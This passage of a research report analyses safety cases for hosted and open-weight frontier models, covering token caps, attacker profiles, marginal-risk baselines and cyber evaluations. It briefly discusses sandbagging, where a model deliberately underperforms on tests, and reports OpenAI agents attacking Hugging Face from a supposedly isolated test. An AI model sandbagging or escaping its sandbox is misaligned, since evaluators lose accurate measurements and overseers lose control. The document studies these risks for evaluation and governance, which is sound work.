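The claim that remains for open weights, that the model is incapable of causing severe harm, becomes harder to make as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicted in 2024 that early safety cases would rely on this inability, and that developers would need other arguments once their models crossed dangerous thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), stated that even without safeguards, the company's most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Less than sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Responding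 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

OpenAI could still argue that safeguards made a hosted Astra safe enough, but a developer that wanted to publish equally capable weights could not. That developer might instead make one of the marginal-risk claims discussed in the next section, which concern how much a release adds to existing danger, not whether the model is dangerous.

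### The two parts of a conditional claim

A conditional inability claim combines a claim about the model with a claim about how people use it. Let *E* be the envelope and *T* the level of performance at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Evaluators can't observe *c*(*m*, *a*), the best result anyone could get from the model, so let *ĉ*(*m*, *a*) be the best result they have obtained. The developer adds a margin μ for whatever they missed and has to show that

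max over *a* in *E* of *ĉ*(*m*, *a*) + μ < *T*.

It also has to show that use outside *E* is rare enough. How rare depends on what could happen out there. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the model can reach *T* inside the envelope after all, because the margin was too small. Let *p*₂ be the chance that someone gets outside the envelope during a year. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the chances of a catastrophe in those two situations, and no catastrophe happens otherwise, the chance of one during the year is

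*R* ≤ *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p*₁ and *h*₁ are both 2%, *p*₂ is 5% and *h*₂ is 1%. Then *R* is at most 0.04% + 0.05% = 0.09%, just below the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable threshold. If *p*₂, the chance of use outside the envelope, were 20%, the bound would rise to 0.24%. More capability tests inside the envelope couldn't bring it under 0.1%, because the outside use alone would contribute 0.2%. The provider would have to strengthen the limit or show that the model does less damage without it.

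The probability *p*₂ covers every way of getting outside the envelope, including extra accounts, a misconfigured access route and theft of the weights. Evidence about logging, detection and security therefore belongs in this part of the claim.

The margin μ is a different problem. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers measure performance on the components of a dangerous task, or on easier versions of it, to see how far the model is from succeeding. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show this distance, but AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network does, because a model that reaches step 11 of 32 is further from success than one that reaches step 30.

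The margin must also cover improvements that people make after the test. Clymer and colleagues say developers can deal with better scaffolds by leaving enough margin for future progress, or by monitoring that progress and withdrawing the model if it becomes dangerous. The second option works only if the weights are secure. Goemans and colleagues recommend monitoring the leaderboards for AI agents and the communities where developers share techniques. They warn that this gives an incomplete picture because some people have reasons to keep their best methods secret. A government, for instance, might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that would make better training data than anything the evaluators have.

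### A cyber safety case for each form of release

Goemans and colleagues' template for cyber risk shows where these differences affect a real argument. The developer starts by claiming that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides this into claims about conventional attacks (those that resemble known ones) and novel attacks.

For conventional attacks, the developer picks specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, someone with technical knowledge but no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The developer must show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer starts with the easiest dangerous scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

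The developer can't safely test attacks on real infrastructure, so it substitutes hacking challenges that require the same skills. It needs evidence that these are good substitutes, such as expert opinion or experiments with human participants, and it needs to know how well apprentices do on them. It then measures the model's performance and argues that the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

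How thoroughly evaluators need to elicit a model's capabilities depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for an unsophisticated attacker, but for a sophisticated one they want evaluators to try different prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until further work brings diminishing returns. They also want separate tests of the model as an autonomous agent, since a skilled attacker might achieve more by building an agent than by using a chat window.

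A hosted provider that offers no fine-tuning could leave fine-tuned versions out of its envelope, but it should still fine-tune the model during testing. Goemans and colleagues recommend this partly as a check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. If a little training on successful examples sharply raises the model's score, the original score may have been misleading. Customers who can't train the model might then find another way to bring out the same ability.

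Novel attacks require a different argument, because nobody can list them in advance. For these, the template relies on the developer's commitments to monitor how people use the model and how threats are changing, revise the safety case if a new danger appears, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this argument could fail because harm might happen faster than the developer can react, and because a company has strong financial reasons not to shut down its product.

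Most of this argument no longer holds after an open-weight release. The developer can still read threat reports and revise its documents, but it can't see private use or take downloaded copies offline, so it has to anticipate novel attacks before release. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modelling, but their template contains no substitute for the emergency shutdown.

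### Every version, for as long as copies exist

For published weights, the developer has to consider every modified model and every set of affordances that an attacker can afford. Let *F*ₜ(*θ*) be the combinations that attacker *θ* can obtain at time *t*. Each combination consists of a version of the model, *m*′, and other resources, *b*. The release is safe against this attacker if

max over *t* of [max over (*m*′, *b*) in *F*ₜ(*θ*) of *c*(*m*′, *b*)] < *T*,

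where *t* runs from the day of release for as long as copies exist.

A hosted provider has a shorter period to cover than an open-weight developer. Clymer and colleagues assess risk over a "deployment window", and say that extending it would require regulators to reassess the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes how engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system. A provider can end a deployment window or decommission a hosted model, but an open-weight developer can do neither for other people's copies.

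The set *F*ₜ(*θ*) also tends to grow because computing gets cheaper, people write better scaffolds and publish new fine-tuned versions, and the older versions usually remain available. Export controls or a shortage of chips could shrink the set for some attackers for a time, but the developer doesn't control these and can't promise they will last.

Developers can reasonably exclude some combinations of affordances, such as any that include a trillion-dollar budget, because no criminal realistically has that much money. But once the weights are open, such a limit is an assumption about the attacker's means, not a restriction that the developer imposes. The claim "No one with less than $50,000 can use these weights to complete the attack" might be true, but the developer can't enforce it.

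### Choosing the attacker

The choice of attacker largely determines how demanding the claim is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe attackers by six attributes before testing: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the dangerous field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. Technical skill, for example, runs from people who can only write prompts, to those who can run a model themselves, to those who can alter its weights, to pioneers who extend what the field thinks possible.

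The table extends the earlier calculation for GLM-5.2 and AISI's simulated corporate attack, at $46 a run, to attackers in higher money tiers. For each budget, it gives the highest success rate per run that would keep an attacker who spends the whole budget below a 10% chance of success. It also gives the number of test runs that would all have to fail to establish, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is below that limit.

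| Zhang's tier, at its upper limit | Attacker's runs | Highest acceptable success rate per run | Test runs needed | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, $1,000 | 21 | 0.5% | about 600 | $28,000 |
| Low, $50,000 | 1,086 | 0.01% | about 31,000 | $1.4 million |
| Moderate, $1 million | 21,739 | 0.0005% | about 620,000 | $28 million |
| High, $10 million | 217,391 | 0.00005% | about 6.2 million | $284 million |

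The developer always needs about 28 times as many runs as the attacker, because

ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 28.

This ratio doesn't depend on the price of a run or the difficulty of the attack. Repeating the dangerous task until failure looks certain is therefore a practical test for the developer only when the attacker has little money. For richer attackers, the developer needs evidence that the model is far from succeeding, such as consistent failure on much easier tasks. The table also understates what a rich attacker could do, since someone with $1 million would probably spend part of it on fine-tuning or longer runs instead of repeating the same attempt 21,739 times.

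Zhang bases the money tiers on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. These figures could justify a $50,000 limit for a claim about typical terrorist cells, but not for a claim about the worst attacks, which cost much more and did much more harm. Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss in the $1 million to $10 million tier.

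Zhang's tiers for time run from less than a day to more than six months. A provider can also shorten a hosted customer's time with the model by banning them, but it can't do that to someone with a downloaded copy. An attacker who can wait also benefits from falling prices and better scaffolds.

Zhang stresses that attackers can be strong in one attribute and weak in another. One example is a graduate researcher in microbiology with a university laboratory and several months, but less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. This person may need help with planning more than with facts. Another is a group of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million who can build software around a model and want results within a week, but know little about their target. Both could be described as "moderately capable", but a test designed for one might miss how the model helps the other.

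The profile also affects how many attempts an evaluator should count, since a rare success becomes likely after enough attempts. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better reflect an attacker's time and money. Evaluators often leave this question open.

The taxonomy's technical tiers can give a misleadingly low bound for open weights. Someone in the lowest tier can't remove a model's refusals or fine-tune it on hacking tasks, but they may be able to use a modified version that an expert has published and someone else hosts. The developer should therefore include in *F*ₜ(*θ*) whatever skilled people are likely to share, even when *θ* is a novice.

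Developers' policies rarely specify an attacker this closely. Zhang examined the published safety policies of twelve companies. Magic's was unusually precise, describing an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others used terms like "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and some described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published descriptions of the attackers they were considering. That makes their claims hard to judge, and they can't correct a poor assumption after release.

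Zhang's taxonomy began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, and there is little evidence for its highest tiers. Zhang checked it against published criteria for good taxonomies, but that check doesn't show that evaluators who use it reach better conclusions. It is useful mainly because it makes assumptions visible. For example, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A reader can see from that wording which attacker the uncertainty concerns.

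### An 8-hour danger level

The same measurements can support a claim for one form of release but not for another. Suppose, for example, that a hosted model becomes too dangerous when its 80% time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 8 hours. AISI estimates that the best current models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate relies on extrapolation, as explained earlier, but the argument holds for any figure above 8 hours.

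The provider declares an envelope of 2.5 million tokens per task, counting retries. To estimate results at other budgets, assume that the horizon in hours, *H*, rises as a power of the number of tokens, *B*:

*H*(*B*) = 2 × (*B* ÷ 2.5 million)^0.65.

The exponent makes the curve pass through both of AISI's estimates. The curve reaches the 8-hour threshold at about 21 million tokens, but with only two points, its shape between them is a guess.

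| What the 2.5-million-token cap covers | Tokens an attacker can use on one task | Horizon | Result for the 8-hour claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task, across all of a person's accounts | 2.5 million | about 2 hours | Passes |
| Each task, but separately for each account | 22.5 million with nine accounts | about 8.3 hours | Fails |
| Each call only | 50 million in 20 full calls | about 14 hours | Fails |
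| Nothing, because the weights are public | As many as the attacker can afford | At least 14 hours with 50 million | Unavailable |

The measured horizon in the passing case is a quarter of the danger level. The developer still has to argue that this margin is large enough to cover better scaffolds and anything else its testers missed, and that people rarely get past the cap.

A provider can't reliably enforce such a cap on a general API, for the reasons given earlier. Enforcement is more promising in a consumer app, but the provider would also have to stop people from continuing the task in a new conversation or under another name.

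A cap on each account doesn't limit total use of the model on a task if an attacker can open several accounts. A cap on each call doesn't limit it either, because a customer can make more calls from a single account. A provider may therefore enforce either cap perfectly and still have no support for its capability claim.

If the developer publishes these weights, the cap no longer applies, and the same 50-million-token budget puts the estimated horizon well past 8 hours. If the weights cost no more to run than the models in AISI's study with Irregular, at most $60 an attempt, an attacker with $1,000 could afford at least sixteen such attempts. Fine-tuning might extend the horizon further. Restricting the claim to poorer attackers would help only if they couldn't afford even one attempt.

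Even a weaker model could cross the threshold if its weights stay available for long enough. Suppose that each year, better scaffolds and further training doubled the length of task that one set of weights could handle. A provider that retests its hosted model every six months would need a result below about 5.7 hours (8 ÷ √2) to stay under the 8-hour threshold until the next test. A developer that wanted its open-weight release to stay under it for five years would need a result below 15 minutes (8 ÷ 32 hours). Five doublings from the same weights is probably pessimistic, since improvements should become harder to find, but a margin that is large enough for a hosted model could still be far too small for an open-weight one.

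A capability claim about a hosted service also becomes outdated as the provider introduces new models. AISI had estimated that the time horizon of the best models, with 2.5 million tokens per task, was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, a model released about nine months later would reach 8 hours within the same cap. For models released over the past year, AISI found the trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If that difference persisted, the gap between what a customer could do with and without the cap would widen with each new model, so a failure of the cap would matter more.

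A real safety case could not rely on the 8-hour threshold as it stands, because a time horizon summarizes performance over many tasks, and a model may solve particular tasks that are much longer than its horizon. For example, Claude Mythos Preview reliably solved AISI's longest tasks even within the 2.5-million-token cap. A developer worried about a specific attack should set the threshold on that attack, or on close substitutes for it, rather than infer from a short average horizon that the model can't carry it out.

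### Whether to assume unlimited use

Given these difficulties, a simpler rule would be to ignore every limit and assess what the model could do with unlimited use. Some evidence favors this. AISI warns that a score from a test with too small a budget can mislead people deciding on deployment and risk. OpenAI accepts that one round of tests can't establish a ceiling, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's policy of treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. The incidents of 2026 also showed that developers can keep trusting failed limits for months, and a provider can always raise a cap later.

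Requiring evaluators to assume unlimited use of every model would discard controls that reduce risk. A safety case concerns a particular use in a particular environment. Suppose one company offers a model only through an app, verifies each user and caps the tokens spent on every task, while a rival publishes equally capable weights. Under this rule, both would get the same assessment, even though the rival has given attackers far more access.

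The company would also have less reason to improve its controls, because evaluators would give it no credit for doing so. Such improvements can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

Evaluators also cannot test unlimited use. Every test stops at some number of tokens, so an evaluator who claims to assume unlimited use has still chosen a budget. AISI is trying to make that choice less arbitrary by looking for "minimum informative budgets", at which more compute no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. It also hopes to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller ones. If either method worked, evaluators could say much more about a model's abilities beyond the largest budget tested.

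The objection is most useful as a reason to separate what evaluators measure from what the developer claims. Suppose two hosted models both have a 2-hour horizon with 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, one reaches 3 hours and the other 14. Both satisfy the 8-hour claim inside the envelope, but a customer who evades the cap can do much more with the model that reaches 14 hours. In the risk formula, that model has a higher *h*₂, so its provider needs stronger evidence that *p*₂ is small. Evaluators have to test beyond the envelope to find this difference, even though the claim covers only use within it.

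The objection is almost entirely right for an open-weight release. The developer cannot enforce any caps of its own, so the remaining question is how large a budget the chosen attacker has.

### The EU code and OpenAI's framework

The European Commission describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

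Under that chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognize that their assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system around the model, other software that people may connect it to, and "the computing resources available at inference", meaning when the model runs. This wording doesn't require providers to assume unlimited use, so a hosted provider with a well-enforced cap could argue that much larger budgets aren't reasonably foreseeable for its customers. That argument would be hard to make for a cap on each call, because the provider can easily foresee that agents will make many calls. The provider of an open-weight model can foresee that people will rent as much computing power as they can pay for.

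The Code also requires signatories to elicit capabilities with methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which summarizes Appendix 3.2. Examples include adapting the amount of compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. The two matching requirements can call for different tests, so a provider that tested only expected use would meet only part of the standard. For example, the expected use of a chat app may involve a few thousand tokens, while a likely misuser may run an agent through dozens of accounts.

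The duties change when a developer publishes the weights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that security controls must prevent unauthorized access until the provider publicly releases or decommissions the model. Theft is no longer a concern after public release because anyone may download the weights. The provider must also submit a report on the model's risks before release and update it as they change. If the model is hosted, the provider can respond to an updated report by lowering a cap or withdrawing the model. If the weights are published, an updated report can warn people and influence the next release, but it can't change what people do with their copies.

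OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates capability from risk. OpenAI commits to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment, then judges the likelihood of severe harm with "threat models that take our safeguards into account". It can still release a model that reaches the High level of capability to customers if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In this report's terms, OpenAI looks first for evidence of inability and, if it can't find enough, relies on a safeguard claim.

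The framework's danger levels already assume some tools and types of attacker. The High level for biology concerns how much a model helps "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The Critical level for cybersecurity can apply to a "tool-augmented" model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, so a developer could not show that a model is below this level by testing it without tools.

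According to Zhang, OpenAI's tests aim for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", adjusted to "the level of expected access". Results from such tests are close to conditional inability claims, and they create a risk of counting the same limit twice. Suppose OpenAI tested a model without fine-tuning because customers couldn't fine-tune it, and then listed the ban on fine-tuning as a safeguard that reduced the remaining risk. The ban would already have lowered the capability result. To avoid this, a developer can report the result with and without each limit and state where in the argument the limit counts.

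These quotations come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 15, 2025. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, after Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the wording may change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published November 18, 2026, describes protections at each stage of a model's life, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release to customers. The developer of an open-weight model can use the same methods before releasing the weights, but it can't monitor what people do with them afterwards.

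Both rules base evaluation on likely attackers and the access they would have, so they can produce different results for hosted and published versions of the same weights. The quoted wording does not set a token budget, an attacker's spending limit or the size of the margin, so two developers could follow the same rule and reach opposite conclusions about one model. Outsiders can check a developer's claim only if its safety case states these figures.

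## Claims that compare a new open-weight model with models already available

A developer that can't show its model is incapable of a dangerous task may still argue that publishing the weights would change little, because attackers can already get similar help elsewhere. This is a claim about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. The claim suits open-weight developers because it doesn't rely on limits they can't enforce, but it depends on which models count as already available, and to whom.

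### Baseline, elicitation and difference

The developer first chooses a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four common kinds: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice can determine whether a model counts as adding risk. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures the risk of ransomware attacks on small companies against a world where criminals make no significant use of AI. Against that baseline, a model that helps with ransomware adds risk even if ten other models offer the same help, although it would add none if those models were the baseline.

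The developer has to elicit both models' abilities equally well. If it gives the new model further training and better tools but tests the existing model without changes, the difference between them will look too large. For a developer trying to show that the difference is small, this error is safer than eliciting more from the existing model, which can hide a real advance.

Finally, the developer estimates the difference. Let *n* be the best result an attacker can get from the new weights, and *g*ᵢ the best result the same attacker can get from existing model *i*, with whatever limits and safeguards apply to them. The release adds

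Δ = max(0, *n* − the largest *g*ᵢ).

A difference in test scores still has to be converted into an estimate of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in harm in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The formula also assumes that attackers pick the single best model. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model is best, or may find it hard to switch. They may also combine models, giving the harmless parts of a plan to a strong hosted model and the parts it refuses to a weaker open one. A new open-weight model with different strengths from existing models can therefore add risk even if its overall score is no higher than theirs.

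### OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI gave more weight to comparisons with existing models for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it would have few ways to intervene after publishing the model. Wallace and colleagues made two comparisons that support different claims.

The comparison with OpenAI's hosted o3 mainly concerned absolute risk. Since o3 was below OpenAI's High danger level, a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss that was no more capable than o3 was probably below it too. This is an inability claim based on comparison with another model.

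The marginal-risk claim came from comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models. In biology, the fairest comparison was between the released gpt-oss without web browsing and the other models as released. On most tests, at least one of the other models scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was already available.

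That conclusion depends on which tests matter. If novices usually get stuck troubleshooting failed experiments, gpt-oss's clear lead on that test matters more than its ties on the others. Wallace and colleagues also treated scores as the only difference between models, though they acknowledged that ease of running or fine-tuning might matter too. A model that is easier to run may add risk even if it scores no higher, because more people can use it.

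For cybersecurity, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it didn't measure how much capability gpt-oss added beyond existing open-weight models. OpenAI relied instead on the low cybersecurity ability of every model it tested.

### A lag of 4 to 7 months

The study of gpt-oss compared one release with its rivals. AISI asked a broader question in July 2026: how long after a closed model reaches a given level of cyber skill does an open-weight model match it? AISI tested two candidates for the strongest open-weight model and looked for closed models with similar results:

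| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Closest closed model on simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, about 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, less than 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older |

The headline range of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test. V4-Pro was further behind on the networks.

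Of the 70 short tasks, AISI classed 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 kept up with the four-month-old models at all four levels. It was still closest to the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, so the estimate doesn't seem to depend on a tight token limit.

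The network results are weaker evidence because AISI used fewer of these tests and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' abilities, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The lag measures how old an equally good closed model is. It doesn't show how much worse an open-weight model is than the best closed model today, or when it will catch up. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI says its results can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

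A lag can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. Suppose the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every *h* months. An open-weight model that trails by *L* months then handles tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(*L*/*h*).

With an invented doubling time of 8 months, a 10-month lag means a factor of about 2.4. With AISI's estimate of 4.7 months, a shorter lag of 7 months means a larger factor, about 2.8. Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Kimi K3*, saying that the lag has fallen but "the months are denser now".

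### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models when the British and American institutes tested it shortly before its weights were released. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it trailed them by 44 percentage points on ExploitBench.

UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, whose tasks all involve one browser engine (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Their estimates for other models drew on more tasks from more areas of security, so K3's has a wider margin of error.

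The institutes didn't convert the results into a lag in months. The Decoder says the results fit AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, and Mowshowitz guesses that K3 is about six months behind across all its abilities, and at least four. On the simulated corporate attack, the lag depends on whether catching up means finishing once or finishing as reliably. K3 finished it in one of ten attempts in July, about three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown that closed models could do it. K3 hasn't matched the two most reliable closed models, which finish it in six or seven attempts out of ten.

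The institutes also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide the models' abilities. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on, but K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

This is the right way to compare the models' skill, but it doesn't show what an unapproved customer could get from each one. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests with standard safeguards. An attacker who can't get past such safeguards may achieve more with K3 than with a much more skilled hosted model.

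### Why a hosted model makes a poor baseline

The K3 comparison shows why a hosted model's full ability is the wrong baseline for an open release. Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that a hosted model scores 80 with its safeguards off, but an attacker with an ordinary account can get only 30 from it. The best existing open-weight model scores 45, and a new one scores 60. The new release seems to add nothing when compared with the hosted model's 80, but that comparison assumes the hosted model's safeguards have already failed. The most the attacker could get before was 45, from the existing open-weight model, so the release adds 15 points.

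OpenAI made a similar choice when it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, because an attacker might jailbreak the hosted model or split a harmful request into harmless ones. People get around hosted limits, sometimes with stolen keys or resold accounts, so a baseline that assumes perfect limits would also be wrong. A better baseline is what testers can get from the hosted service, with its protections running, given the same time and money as the attacker. If they reliably reach 80, the developer can use 80 as the baseline.

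Even then, the baseline may not last. A provider can fix a weakness in a hosted model or withdraw the model, as OpenAI plans to do with o3, while copies of the open-weight model remain. An open-weight release that at first added nothing to what was already available can therefore add something later, even if its weights stay the same.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has this problem. The framework, a collaboration between the safety organization Concordia AI and GLM's open-weight developer, Z.AI, bases its precautions on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance. As closed models improve, a new open-weight model with K3's abilities would move towards the lighter category,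 even though it could do just as much damage.

Other rules in the framework should limit this effect. Under the framework, absolute danger levels would suspend a release, and open-weight models should reach those levels at a lower capability than hosted ones because users can remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues also want developers to test the most dangerous versions of a model that others could make. These rules protect the public better than the comparison with closed models does.

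### Many small steps

A series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each adds little. Suppose a rule allowed any open-weight model that averaged no more than six steps beyond its best predecessor on the simulated 32-step attack. K3 would pass because it averaged 17 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The next three models could average 23, 29 and 32 and still satisfy the rule, though the last would complete the attack every time. Each release could come from a different company.

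Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their own study and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, saying that approval of an open release must not depend on a comparison with the previous one, which it calls a "slippery slope".

One argument for release is that withholding a model does little good once four equally capable ones are available to download. This is mostly right, but it justifies only releases that add almost nothing to what is already available, not a series of releases that each add a little.

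A fixed baseline shows the total increase over successive models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline such as the technology of 2023 with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. A developer could report marginal risk against both. OpenAI already uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its High level in biology. In the invented rule above, a fixed baseline would show that the third model after K3 could do 21 more steps than GLM-5.2.

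A developer also needs an absolute ceiling. If it can show that the model is below the ceiling, it has made an inability claim and hardly needs the marginal-risk comparison. If it can't, the comparison is a strong argument only when Δ is close to zero. The developer of the most capable open-weight model yet will find it hardest both to make an inability claim and to argue that its release adds no risk.

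Hosted providers can use the same reasoning to weaken their own limits. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that reducing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge a rival's abilities and safeguards well enough. They also warn that one careless company could lead others to keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other.

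### What hosted limits achieve if open models follow

If open-weight models keep following within months, hosted limits delay attackers' access to an ability but don't prevent it. The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do with it. If they need *d* months to prepare and open-weight models follow after *L* months, the public is exposed for

max(0, *d* − *L*) months.

AISI describes the lag between the best closed systems and comparable open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can use the closed systems. The lag helps only if they get access early and act on it, and if the hosted limits hold in the meantime. A company that can fix its software in three months would be ready before an open-weight model arrived four months behind the closed one. If preparation takes three years, even a seven-month lag leaves 29 months of exposure.

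This bears on Dario Amodei's argument in a July 2026 post for Anthropic. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He says that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, whom the ban is unlikely to cover. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years.

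Amodei's biology example is the best argument for keeping some weights private permanently, since no plausible lag would give defenders enough time. His proposal has practical gaps, though. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, including in China. Regulators would also need a rule for what counts as too dangerous and an assumption about how users will modify the weights. If they tested an open-weight model only as released, they would repeat the mistake that OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning was meant to correct. Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with open ones, which is a reason to check its evidence but doesn't make the argument wrong.

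*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter backed by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, concedes that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. It adds that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a supposedly isolated test, which supports these last two points.

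But a provider can give defenders access to capable models without publishing the weights. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is an even weaker argument. Honest users have reason to install the corrected version when someone finds a flaw in open-source software, but an attacker with an unsafe model has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Many of the signatories also profit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them.

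The letter's best evidence is Hugging Face's own experience. CBS News reported that the company's investigators turned to open-weight models after Claude's safeguards blocked their work. They needed help immediately, and no provider could refuse or delay their use of an open-weight model. The case also suggests that defenders don't always need the most capable model, because models some months behind were good enough for this work.

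A single incident can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Attackers can use the same models and also avoid refusals. But until providers can approve defenders within hours of an emergency, open-weight models are a sensible backup. Those already available can serve that purpose without anyone releasing more dangerous ones.

Gomes offers some evidence that restrictions push people toward less supervised channels. For example, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months, and in one survey, 69% of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Gomes also notes that most countries can't train advanced models themselves, so restrictions would leave them dependent on foreign providers.

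The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not how many do or whether total misuse stays the same. Employees who use a banned chatbot at work are very different from attackers who need a model without safeguards. Gomes doesn't claim that displacement is inevitable. Restrictions combined with subsidized access to monitored services could keep more users where someone can supervise them. This is an argument for better hosted access as well as for open weights.

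Gomes would prefer to distribute weights widely and put controls in the chips that run them. One proposed rule would make chips record large training runs, and another would tie the most capable models to approved machines. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without these controls would remain in use for years. The first rule would also miss the easiest danger to create, since removing a model's refusals takes very little training. The second would restore some of a hosted provider's control, but users could no longer run the weights wherever they like.

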